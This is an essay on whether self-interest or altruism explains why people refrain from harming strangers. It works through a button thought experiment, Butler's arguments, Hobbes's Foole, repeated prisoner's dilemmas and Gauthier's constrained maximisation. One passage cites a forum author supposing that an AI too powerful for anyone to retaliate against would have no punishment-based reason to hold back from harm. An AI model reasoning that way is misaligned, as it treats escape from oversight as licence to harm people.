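# Self-interest and altruism as grounds for concern for others

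## What the question asks, and a test case

Egoism and altruism are rival accounts of why people act, especially why they help others or avoid harming them. Egoists hold that every such act ultimately serves the agent's own interest, while defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes care about another person's welfare for that person's sake. The dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* counts Thomas Hobbes, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Nietzsche as egoists of some kind, and Joseph Butler, David Hume, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Adam Smith as their opponents. May's *Psychological Egoism* (2011) names only Hobbes and Bentham as having clearly endorsed egoism. If the egoists are right, people will treat each other decently only when doing so serves their own interests, and anyone who designs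 laws or institutions has to work within that limit.

A simple decision illustrates the dispute. You can press a button that gives you 10 units of benefit and causes a stranger 20 units of harm. If you don't press it, nothing happens to either of you. The units measure how much better or worse a life goes for the person living it, so the stranger loses twice what you gain. Most people say they would not press the button. Why wouldn't they?

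What people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) asked 26 people to imagine that they had £20, which they could spend to spare another volunteer a series of painful electric shocks or keep for themselves, with a chance of multiplying it up to tenfold. Only 7% said they would keep any of it. A separate group of 20 people took part in 20 rounds that they believed were real. In each round they could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel a shock, and then they watched the result on video. The videos were recordings, and nobody was being shocked in the next room. Everyone in this group kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. The groups are small and the tasks differ, since the imagined version put the whole choice in one question, but the gap is far too large to treat "I would not press" as a forecast. Still,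 people in the real task gave up £7.48 on average to spare a near-stranger pain, so there is restraint to explain, though less than people claim. This restraint does not look like a simple dislike of electric shocks, because Fradera (2014), in *A shocking result*, reports an experiment in which people were more willing to hurt themselves for profit than to hurt somebody else.

### What a person wants in the end

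The natural answer to the question is "I didn't want to hurt her." An egoist can accept that answer and still disagree with an opponent about why you didn't want to hurt her.

Philosophers usually approach this through an account of practical reasoning in which a desire and a belief together produce a further desire. Suppose you want to keep your job, and you believe that your employer will sack anyone who presses. You therefore want not to press. You also believe that you are clumsy, so you want to keep your hands in your pockets, and you put them there. The desire not to press is instrumental, meaning that you have it because you believe not pressing will lead to something else you desire. If you stop believing that your employer cares, you lose that desire too, unless you have another reason for it. The desire to keep your job may itself be instrumental, resting on a desire for money,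 which rests on a desire for comfort. But the chain cannot be infinite or circular, so it must end in an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake.

Psychological egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are for one's own welfare. Psychological hedonism is the form of egoism that limits these desires to one's own pleasure and freedom from pain. Psychological altruism is the claim that some ultimate desires are for another's welfare. As May points out, a claim about all ultimate desires is much harder to defend than a claim about some. One ultimate desire for one stranger's good would refute egoism, while altruism is consistent with any number of self-interested acts. He also prefers "self-interested" to "selfish", because a person who wants a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody is seeking her own benefit without being selfish.

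The two claims can also both be false, because some desires aren't for anyone's welfare. Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who also made the best-known argument against egoism, gave the example of revenge. Someone who wants an enemy to suffer does not want the enemy to do well, and may not be seeking any benefit for herself. Whether anyone wants another's harm as an ultimate desire is a harder question. People also want great works of art to survive and space exploration to continue. May borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will, so that he could not hope to see it. In the button case, the most important desire of this kind is the desire to do one's duty. If you leave the button alone because pressing it would be wrong, with no further motive, then egoism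 is false, but you have given no evidence of altruism.

Economists make a different distinction. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines social preferences, also called other-regarding preferences, as those of a person whose utility depends on what happens to other people as well as on her own pay-offs. This definition includes revenge and envy. If you have an other-regarding preference, the stranger's fate therefore makes a difference to your choice, but you need not wish the stranger well, or do so for the stranger's sake.

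Some desires are hard to classify as self-interested or altruistic. A person may want her friend's suffering to end and also want to be the one who ends it, and it is unclear whose good the second desire is for. May discusses a different problem case, in which John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. If that desire is ultimate, it counts as a desire for someone else's good, even though the man is John. The classification depends on how the agent thinks of the person who benefits, even if the agent is wrong about who that is.

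### What moves people and what ought to move them

The egoism discussed so far is a claim about psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes it from two other doctrines that share the name. Ethical egoism is the claim that I morally ought to perform an action if and only if, and because, performing it maximises my self-interest. Rational egoism is the same claim without the restriction of "ought" to morality.

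These neither imply psychological egoism nor follow from it. You might leave the button alone out of real concern for the stranger and, as a rational egoist, think yourself a fool for passing up 10 units. Or you might ultimately desire only your own welfare and still fail to press when pressing would be best for you, because you are weak-willed or have misjudged the odds. Psychological egoism is a claim about what people aim at, and people can fail to achieve their aims. The button therefore raises two questions. One is whether self-interest explains why people refrain from pressing it. The other is whether self-interest would keep a clear-headed agent from pressing once that agent had worked out exactly what it would lose by doing so. An account of human motives might answer the first question but not help with the second.

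All three doctrines also require a definition of self-interest. If it means getting whatever you want, then the person who wants the stranger unharmed serves her own interest by holding back, and psychological egoism is trivially true of everybody. To make a claim that evidence could refute, an egoist has to define self-interest more narrowly, such as the satisfaction of desires about oneself.

### Four things called altruism

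The word "altruism" has caused at least as much confusion. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, found researchers in different fields, and sometimes the same researchers on a single page, using it for different things. They distinguish four senses:

- Psychological altruism concerns motives. An action is altruistic if it results only from motivations directed at improving others' interests and welfare.
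- Biological altruism, which they call reproductive, concerns survival and offspring. A behaviour is altruistic if it raises other organisms' fitness and permanently lowers the actor's own.
- Behavioural altruism concerns costs and benefits of any kind. A behaviour is altruistic if it benefits others at some cost to the agent, who has no foreseeable way of getting compensation from it.
- Preference altruism concerns what a person prefers. An action is altruistic if it results from preferences for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself, whatever lies behind those preferences.

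In their example, a woman goes without luxuries and gives the money to charity. She reliably prefers that others do better at her expense, so she is a preference altruist. If she gives because she expects a warm glow or hopes to improve her chances of entering Paradise, she is still a preference altruist but not a psychological one. She is probably not a biological altruist in either case, since nothing suggests that her donations reduce the number of her descendants. A worker bee that spends its life rearing the queen's young is a biological altruist whether or not it has any motives.

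An economist who watches people leave the button alone and records a preference for the stranger's welfare has therefore not contradicted the egoist, whose claim is about why people have that preference.

The "only" in Clavien and Chapuisat's first definition is stricter than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down near children both because she cares about them and because she wants to avoid a charge of reckless driving. Her caution seems both altruistic and self-interested, and psychological altruism, as a thesis about people, requires only the first motive, provided it is ultimate. The example also shows that taking care not to hurt someone can be as altruistic as helping. It doesn't show how much the driver would give up for the children, because slowing down may require no sacrifice, and the law also gives her a reason to do it.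 In the button case, holding back means giving up 10 units, and the versions below also remove the law, among other things.

### Three routes to restraint, and four versions of the button

Even if you care only about your own future experience, you may have reason not to press the button, provided you expect pressing it to bring you something bad enough to outweigh the 10 units. That harm could come from three sources.

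*I will be punished.* Other people may fine you, shun you or refuse to deal with you again. If you are a believer, you may also fear punishment from God. Mill proposed using people's fear of displeasing both others and "the Ruler of the Universe" to make them behave as utilitarians.

*I will feel bad.* Abraham Lincoln was supposedly arguing that all motives are self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. Told that he had just refuted himself, he replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* has a similar story about Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar and explained that it relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. Guilt belongs here too. Psychologists often class it as self-punishment, but unlike punishment by others, it needs no witness, and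 that is the difference that matters in the button case.

If a stranger's pain might turn out to be yours, it is prudent to take it into account. In everyday life this argument is mostly a trick, but philosophers have described arrangements in which an agent could have real doubts about which person it is or will be.

An egoist has other routes besides these three. On some theories of welfare, being virtuous is itself part of living well, so pressing would make your life worse even if you never felt any effect. But only those three work through what an agent expects to experience, and which of them are available depends on what you know about the button.

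| Version | What you know before choosing | Punishment | Feeling bad | Being the one harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public press | Others will learn what you did | Open | Open | Closed |
| Secret press | Nobody else will ever learn of it | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Forgotten press | Nobody else will learn of it, and you will forget it | Closed | Open until you forget | Closed |
| Uncertain press | Nobody else will learn of it, and you may turn out to be the stranger | Closed | Open | Open |

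When the press is public, all the ordinary motives apply. The secret press removes the witnesses, and for anyone who fears divine punishment it has to remove God as well. A forum post called *inside omega* describes a similar button that gives you $1 million and kills a stranger by an electrocution so painful that you would pay $10 million to avoid it. The post stipulates that nobody will ever reward you for holding back. One commenter objected that this is almost never true, and that human moral instincts evolved among creatures who usually did get found out. The author replied that it would be true of an artificial intelligence so powerful that nobody could retaliate against it. Both points seem fair. A person may refuse to press in secret partly because they suspect the secret will get out. The secret version therefore depends on what you believe about your situation, and being told that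 the press is secret may not convince you.

Forgetting removes the sleepless nights, but you still feel uneasy with your finger on the button, before there is anything to forget. In a stricter version, the memory would vanish the instant you pressed the button, leaving only whatever you feel while deciding.

The uncertain press adds a self-interested reason not to press, and the strength of that reason depends on the details. If *p* is the probability that you will find yourself living the stranger's life instead of the presser's, pressing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. Pressing is then in your interest only if *p* is below one third. *Inside omega* involves Omega, a stock figure in puzzles of this kind that predicts people perfectly. Omega makes its prediction by living through a simulation of you and of the stranger, and afterwards it remembers having been both. You cannot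 tell whether you are the real person or Omega in the middle of its prediction. If you are the real person, pressing brings you $1 million. If you are Omega, you get both the million and the pain, a net loss of $9 million. At even odds, pressing is worth minus $4 million, so a self-interested agent would not press. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 20, pressing is worth 10 − 20*q*, where *q* is the probability that you are Omega, which is zero at even odds.

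All of this depends on your having the doubt. A presser who will in fact be the stranger, but doesn't suspect it, has no more self-interested motive to hold back than John has to put out the fire in the mirror.

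## Arguments that every motive is self-interested

If psychological egoism is true, anyone who leaves the secret button alone does so because she expects to gain or avoid something, and she would press it if she stopped expecting that. This is a strong claim about everyone, and most people who make it have no experiments to cite. They point out that every desire a person acts on is her own, that getting what she wants pleases her, that one can imagine a selfish motive behind any kind act, and that a theory with one kind of motive is simpler than a theory with two. None of these points proves egoism, but the most famous argument against it also fails.

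### Hobbes and Bentham

Hobbes and Bentham are the usual authorities for egoism, but May notes that they mostly assumed it rather than arguing for it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good", and concluded that nobody gives a gift without intending some good to himself. Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by claiming that pain and pleasure determine what we will do as well as what we ought to do.

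Scholars disagree about whether either man was an egoist in the relevant sense. The egoistic reading of Hobbes was once dominant, but scholars now widely reject it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her work on Hobbes, Lechner cites Bernard Gert and Francis McNeilly as denying that he held the view in *Leviathan*, although she says it is detectable in his earlier books *The Elements* and *De Cive*. The sentence about voluntary acts comes from *Leviathan*, so anyone who agrees with Gert and McNeilly has to read it another way. Perhaps Hobbes meant by a man's "good" whatever the man desires, in which case the sentence means little more than that people do what they want.

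Bentham's position is hard to determine for a similar reason. In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, he wrote that no human act can be "disinterested" in the widest sense of the word. Yet he also listed pleasures and pains of sympathy, which go with desires for other people's welfare, and he left sympathy out of his definition of self-regarding motives. His wide sense of "interest" therefore covers goodwill towards all mankind. The table leaves unclear whether a sympathetic person wants others to do well for their sake or, as egoism holds, for the pleasure that sympathy brings her.

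### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The argument from ownership has two premises:

1. Whenever I act voluntarily, I act on a desire of my own.
2. Whenever I act on a desire of my own, I am pursuing something for myself.
3. So whenever I act voluntarily, I am pursuing something for myself.

Nobody would deny the first premise, since my desires could hardly be anyone else's. But people slide from it to the second without noticing that the second is a different claim. Joel Feinberg (1978), in an essay also called *Psychological Egoism*, replied that whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, not on where it comes from. If you want the stranger unharmed, the desire is yours, but its object is her welfare. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, drew the same distinction with two people who each cook a special meal for a spouse. Both act on their own interests, and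 both will probably enjoy the result. But one is interested in the spouse's happiness, while the other wants only her own satisfaction and would skip the cooking if she could get that satisfaction another way.

An egoist can rescue the second premise by defining self-interest as getting whatever one prefers, but this makes egoism trivially true. An agent that wanted only for strangers to do well, and would starve itself to bring this about, would count as an egoist, though nobody would call it self-interested. So would Williams's madman when he provides for his chimpanzees' tea party, and so would any other possible agent that acts on preferences. Because this version of egoism rules nothing out, we cannot use it to predict who will press the button. We can only say afterwards that each person did what they preferred.

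The definition also removes the sacrifice from the button case. The 10 units were supposed to measure how much better a person's life would go if she pressed the button. If her life goes better whenever she gets what she prefers, then someone who prefers not to press gives up nothing when she doesn't. But she still goes without the money or comfort the button offered, and the dispute was about why she would accept that.

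### Pleasure, and Butler's reply

People who find the ownership argument convincing may be confusing two meanings of "satisfaction". In one sense, a desire is satisfied when what you wanted happens, even if you never hear of it. In the other, satisfaction is a feeling, and this is the sense hedonism requires. The usual argument for hedonism is that because people feel pleasure when they get what they want, pleasure must be what they wanted all along, and everything else was a means to it.

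Feinberg doubted that getting what we want always brings pleasure, because people often get exactly what they wanted and feel nothing, or feel worse. Even if pleasure always followed, that wouldn't show that people act for the sake of it. Feinberg borrowed an example from the psychologist William James, in which an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

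Butler went further and used the pleasure as evidence against the hedonist. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food. The pleasure of getting a thing presupposes that you wanted it. A runner who comes second is delighted if she hoped for a place in the top three and disappointed if she cared only about winning. Feinberg applied this to Lincoln and the piglets, asking how saving them could have given Lincoln any peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them.

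Many philosophers took this to be the end of egoism. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who gave the argument the name "Butler's stone", showed that it has a gap. May sets out their objection with two causal chains:

- Desire for food → eating → pleasure
- Ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's argument shows at most that a desire for food came before the pleasure of eating. Egoists accept that people want food, or want piglets to be safe, but claim that these desires are instrumental. Butler's premises are consistent with that claim, because the desire for food would come before the pleasure whether people wanted food for its own sake or as a means to pleasure.

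Feinberg's question about Lincoln is still a good one, because the egoist has to explain why drowning piglets would trouble a man who had no ultimate concern for them. Perhaps people are built so that squealing upsets them, and they learn that a rescue stops it. Similarly, plenty of people can't bear the sound of a fork scraping on a plate, though they have no concern for the plate. I have no idea how one would rule out this explanation by reflection alone.

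To strengthen the premise, Butler's defenders would have to say that pleasure presupposes an *ultimate* desire for whatever produced it. May objects that this assumes what they set out to prove. It also seems false as a general rule, since a hot bath can be pleasant for someone who took it only to relax. Feinberg did defend something close to it, by describing a man called Jones who has no curiosity, no taste for art or sport, no concern for anyone's misery, and a consuming desire to be happy. Feinberg thought that Jones would be wretched, and that the happiness of other people therefore proves they want things besides happiness for their own sake. Happy people surely want other things, but to show that they want them for their own sake, Feinberg needs it to be true that nobody can enjoy what she values only as a means. That is a claim about human psychology, and an invented character is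 not evidence for it. If Jones did exist, he would be an unhappy egoist, which is consistent with egoism because the theory doesn't say that people get the happiness they want.

Another of Feinberg's arguments depends on what "pleasure" means. If it means pleasant sensations, hedonism is testable but very hard to believe, because it implies that the Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves alight and threw themselves at German tanks were seeking pleasant sensations. If it means the gratification of getting what one wants, Feinberg saw an infinite regress, because people would want only the satisfaction of their desires, which would themselves be desires for satisfaction, and so on. This works against someone who says that people desire nothing except gratification, but not against an egoist who allows instrumental desires. She can answer that the satisfaction comes from getting food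 or company, which people want for the gratification it brings.

The part of Butler's argument that survives limits the evidence that egoists can use. Suppose that you refuse to press and feel pleased with yourself. Someone who cared about the stranger would feel that way on learning that she was safe, and so might someone who refused in order to feel pleased. The good feeling therefore does not support egoism. Lincoln's remark about peace of mind is weak evidence for the same reason, even if he reported his feelings accurately.

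### The soldier and the grenade

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a different kind of case as more damaging to egoism. A soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. If asked why, he would probably say that he wanted to save them or that it was his duty, and he would find it ridiculous to suggest that he was looking after himself.

The egoist may answer that the soldier was lying or deceiving himself. Perhaps he believed he could not live with himself if he let the others die, and chose death over years of guilt. That may be true of some soldiers, but we have no reason to think it true of all of them, and a person who would feel guilty may already want to do what is right for its own sake. It would also be remarkable for the soldier to conclude, in the few seconds before the explosion, that the rest of his life would be worse for him than no life at all,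 as this explanation requires. A hedonist could more plausibly say that he felt unbearable horror at that moment and jumped to end it. This is possible, but it is a guess, since nobody can now question him.

Another answer is that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, so he must have been pursuing his own interest. This relies on the preference definition again. A second soldier who saves himself by pushing somebody else onto the grenade also does what he most wants to do. If that is all self-interest means, the two men are equally selfish, and the egoist can no longer describe the most obvious difference between them.

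The egoist might also say that the soldier came to care about others only because, as a child, he found that caring benefited him. Even if he acquired the desire that way, the desire he acted on was to save the others. An egoist who grants that the soldier wanted this for its own sake has given up egoism.

### Hidden motives and simplicity

The suggestion that the soldier deceived himself draws on a broader argument. People often hide selfish motives, even from themselves, and we can think of a selfish motive that would explain any apparently unselfish act. A philanthropist may want gratitude, and a martyr may want self-esteem. So perhaps the real motive is always selfish. Feinberg respected this argument more than the others because it contains no mistake in logic, but it is inconclusive. Showing that a motive could have produced an act does not show that it did, and the egoist would need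 a great deal of evidence to show that what is often true of our motives is always true.

Hume thought that egoists had the burden of proof. He asked what self-interest could motivate a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. The example is powerful, but it relies on taking the mother's feelings at face value. May points out that most psychologists think many of our motives are hidden from introspection, so a sincere "I did it for her" doesn't settle the matter. A sincere confession of selfishness doesn't settle it either. A colleague who covers your shift and grumbles that he needed the overtime may be hiding his kindness, possibly even from himself. If motives are that hard to see, egoists are no more entitled than anyone else to say what the hidden ones are.

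Egoists also appeal to simplicity. We work hard to please the boss, return a lost wallet to avoid guilt and say thank you for dinner to avoid disapproval. If self-interest can explain everything we do, they argue, there is no need for a second kind of ultimate desire. May replies that simplicity is at best a tie-breaker between theories that do equally well in other respects, and whether egoism does equally well is the point in dispute. It also isn't clear that egoism is simpler. An egoist has to explain fewer kinds of ultimate desire but has to credit people with many more beliefs about what will benefit them, including the soldier's belief about the rest of his life. If he just wanted to save the others, he needed to believe only that his body would stop the blast.

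### What an egoist would have to show

Argument alone therefore neither proves egoism nor quite refutes it. Feinberg suspected egoists of protecting their theory from any possible evidence, and those who rely on the preference definition do this. But as May notes, an egoist can say what would prove her wrong, namely one ultimate desire for something other than a person's own welfare. She then has a real theory, and she has to find out whether people have such desires.

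The philosopher Michael Slote suggested in 1964 that psychology might provide the support that the traditional arguments lacked. According to the then-popular behaviourist theories of learning, people start with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives through reward. In May's account of Slote's paper, the acquired motives never become independent of the basic drives, so the desire to help others dies out if every reward that matters to those drives is cut off. If that were true of everyone, egoism would be true, and neither the point about ownership nor Butler's stone would count against it. Slote concluded only that there was some reason to think egoism might be true, and he seems to have rejected it later. Psychologists have since moved away from behaviourism. Children as young as 14 months also help people spontaneously, which makes it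 unlikely that rewards taught them all of their concern for others, though it doesn't show what their ultimate motive is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has produced evidence that desires for other people's good fade once they are no longer rewarded.

Some writers defend weaker claims instead. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed "predominant egoism", the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and that when they do, the sacrifice is usually small and the gain to others large, or the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. A single heroic soldier does not refute this view. But the view gives little reason to expect someone to refrain from pressing the secret button, because the person harmed is a stranger and would lose only twice what the presser gains.

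LaFollette accepts that people can act from concern for others, but claims that a person will *keep* doing something only if it has the effect of satisfying what she sees as her self-interest. You might once refuse to press the button purely for the stranger's sake. But if you faced it every morning and refusing never satisfied you, LaFollette would expect you to start pressing it. He finds this close to obvious, and it may be right. But he risks making the claim empty if he treats the mere fact that someone keeps refusing as proof that refusing satisfies her. To test the claim, or egoism itself, researchers have to separate kind acts from their rewards and see whether people still perform them, as the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to do.

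## Not harming others for fear of retaliation or lost cooperation

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave as the shepherd did. In his view, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and they most fear being wronged without being able to take revenge. Few are strong enough to get away with wronging others and avoid being wronged themselves, so people agree not to wrong one another, and they call this agreement justice.

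The ring lets its wearer press the button in secret. If Glaucon is right, people who leave the button alone in public would press it as soon as they put on the ring. Socrates answers that injustice disorders the soul of the person who commits it, even if nobody finds out. Someone who thinks that fear of other people is enough to restrain us cannot use that answer. They have to show that people risk retaliation in more cases than Glaucon supposed.

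### The price of pressing

Suppose you care only about your own future, and you keep the 10 units even if someone catches you. Let *c* be the chance that someone catches you and *F* the penalty, measured in the same units. Pressing is then worth 10 − *cF*, so you have no reason to press when *cF* is at least 10. The penalty therefore has to be at least 40 if the chance is one in four, and at least 1,000 if it is one in a hundred.

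The stranger's loss of 20 doesn't appear in this calculation. If the button did 2,000 units of harm, you would still press it whenever *cF* was below 10. The size of the harm matters to you only if it changes what other people do, perhaps because the police search harder for a killer than for a thief. A penalty equal to the harm may not deter you, since a penalty of 20 is enough only if the chance of getting caught is at least one half.

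### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes thought that agreements needed this kind of backing. In the chapter of *Leviathan* reproduced in Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he wrote that a coercive power must hold people to their covenants "by the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them. He then considered an opponent, the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that we call breaking them unjust. But he asks why, if each person's survival and contentment are his own business, a person shouldn't break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. His best example is a man who can seize a kingdom, because a king no longer has to worry about what others say about him or could do to him.

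Hobbes gave two reasons for keeping a covenant when the other party has already performed, or when some power can make him perform. He did not count promises as covenants if neither side had any security that the other would keep them. His first reason is that an act likely to destroy you is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well. His second is that nobody can survive alone without a common power, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenants, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, can join or stay in a society only if its members make a mistake about him, and he cannot count on their mistakes. Hobbes also argued that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and that if he does, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

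This is a good argument against open treachery, but it depends on the word "declares", and someone who breaks faith in secret declares nothing. Hobbes can reply that people overestimate their ability to keep secrets and that exposure would do them enormous harm. For many actual frauds that would be sound advice. But because the advice rests on probabilities, it gives a man no reason to keep a covenant when he has good evidence that nobody will find out, or when what he stands to gain is worth the risk of exile.

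### When the same people meet again

Game theorists have made the argument about lost allies more precise. The stranger in the single-button case has no move to make, so suppose instead that two people each have a button that gives its owner 10 and leaves the other person 20 worse off. If neither presses, both get 0. If both press, both get −10. If only one presses, she gets 10 and the other gets −20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by 10 if she presses, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither presses than if both do.

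The standard symbols for the four payoffs are *T* (temptation), for defecting while the other player cooperates; *R* (reward), for mutual cooperation; *P* (punishment), for mutual defection; and *S* (sucker), for cooperating while the other player defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so a selfish player defects in a single round.

Now suppose that the players meet repeatedly and neither knows which round will be the last. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a player is impatient or if the relationship may end. Suppose also that your partner retaliates permanently, cooperating until you first defect and defecting for ever afterwards. If you always cooperate, you get

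*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

If you defect now, you get *T* once and *P* in every later round, since you may as well keep defecting against someone who always defects:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when *R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ *T* − δ(*T* − *P*), and therefore

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

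The numerator, *T* − *R*, is what you gain by cheating once. With the commonly used payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. The two buttons happen to give the same threshold, since (10 − 0)/(10 + 10) is also 0.5.

So two people who care nothing for each other can leave their buttons alone for years. But the condition shows only that cooperation is your best reply to a partner who plays this way. If you expect her to defect every time, your best reply is to defect every time too, however patient you are. A large enough temptation also makes defection the better choice for almost anyone. If *T* rises from 5 to 100 in the standard game, cooperation requires a δ of about 0.98. The Foole is in roughly this position when he sees a chance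 at the crown.

Experiments support the main prediction, that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó reported on students who played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with chance deciding after each round whether the match continued. They cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, about 27% when the chance was one half, and about 38% when it was three quarters. Later experiments, which Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed in 2018, found the same pattern. Even at three quarters, though, Dal Bó's students defected more often than they cooperated. Those who cooperated when there was no chance of another round may have cared about their partners, or they may have misunderstood the game.

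### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The argument from repetition does not answer the Foole if he meets his partner only once. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer him in this case too, by asking what sort of person it is in one's interest to be. He distinguished a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever best serves her own utility, from a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to hold back from doing so for the sake of fair cooperation. Utility here measures whatever a person prefers, but Gauthier wanted the argument to work without appealing to feelings for others, so we can treat both characters as selfish.

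Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reduces Gauthier's definition to a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser estimates how likely the other person is to cooperate, and cooperates if she expects to do better that way than under mutual defection. The constraint is that she doesn't ask whether cheating would be better still. If she expects the other person to defect, she defects too, so not just anyone can exploit her.

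First suppose that everyone can see what everyone else is like. In the two-button game, a straightforward maximiser gets −10 from every meeting, because anyone who sees what she is will press. Let *r* be the chance that the person you meet is a constrained maximiser. If you are one too, you get 0 with probability *r* and −10 otherwise, which is −10(1 − *r*) on average. This is better than −10 unless there are no other constrained maximisers, in which case it is the same. A selfish person who could choose her character would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser, even for a single meeting with no police.

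People are not so easy to read, and Gauthier knew it. He replaced full transparency with translucency, which Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes as a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of decision-maker someone is. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and both cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings, both people defect. The expected payoffs in the two-button game are then:

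- for a constrained maximiser, −10 + 10*rp* − 10(1 − *r*)*q*
- for a straightforward maximiser, −10 + 20*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

*p*/*q* > (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + (1 − *r*)(*P* − *S*)/[*r*(*R* − *P*)].

If half the population are constrained maximisers, the disposition benefits them only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a cheat. If only a tenth are, they must be more than eleven times as likely. The disposition is therefore most beneficial where it is already common and people are good judges of character, and a lone cooperator among skilled liars should not adopt it.

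The calculation also leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximiser trusts another who fails to trust her back. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, reworked the argument to allow for accidental exploitation but still found it defective. He thought it might apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff makes the related complaint that Gauthier treats each act as a choice among people who respond to one another, but holds everyone else's disposition fixed when he compares dispositions. If other people are also choosing their dispositions, *r* depends on their reasoning about you and about each other. Gauthier called the choice of a disposition a heuristic device, but Mintoff doubts that this removes the inconsistency.

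Mintoff points out that even two perfectly transparent constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate. If I will cooperate only if I expect you to, and you will cooperate only if you expect me to, neither of us yet has a reason to expect anything. Richmond Campbell suggested that constrained maximisers should look for a different property in each other, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second, which would at least give them something to recognise.

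### Rational to be, irrational to do

Another objection is that even if you benefit from having the disposition, you may have no reason to act on it when the time comes. *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the problem. In the version in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a forum post, you are dying in a desert when Omega, the perfect predictor from the million-dollar button, finds you. It will rescue you only if it predicts that you will pay it one cent afterwards. You are clearly better off being someone who would pay. But once you are safe in town, you gain nothing by paying. You could say that paying is now irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would pay.

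Gauthier held that if agents should accept the theory of constrained maximisation, then it is the correct theory of rational conduct, and not merely a useful thing to believe (Darwall 2022). MacIntosh sets out the same step in *Two Gauthiers?*, where it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and once you have it, it is rational to act morally towards others who share it.

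Parfit thought that a rational disposition does not always make the acts that follow from it rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, he described a man whose best defence against an armed robber is a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but his ravings under its influence are not. Gauthier's reply seems weak here. If a rational disposition makes the resulting acts rational, it is hard to see why the rational decision to take the drug doesn't make the ravings rational too.

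In the button case, whether the agent will still do the act matters more than what we call it. If you can drop your disposition to pay once the rescuer has driven you to town, it is in your self-interest to do so, and a rescuer who foresees this will leave you in the desert. The disposition is useful only if you keep it after it no longer benefits you. A commenter on the forum post suggests how this works in humans, without perfect predictors. People are bad at lying, fairly good at reading body language, and dislike breaking promises. The driver sees that you are sincere, and you pay because breaking your word would bother you more than losing the money. That is plausible, but it means that the hitchhiker no longer fears retaliation when she pays. She pays either to avoid feeling bad or to keep her word for its own sake.

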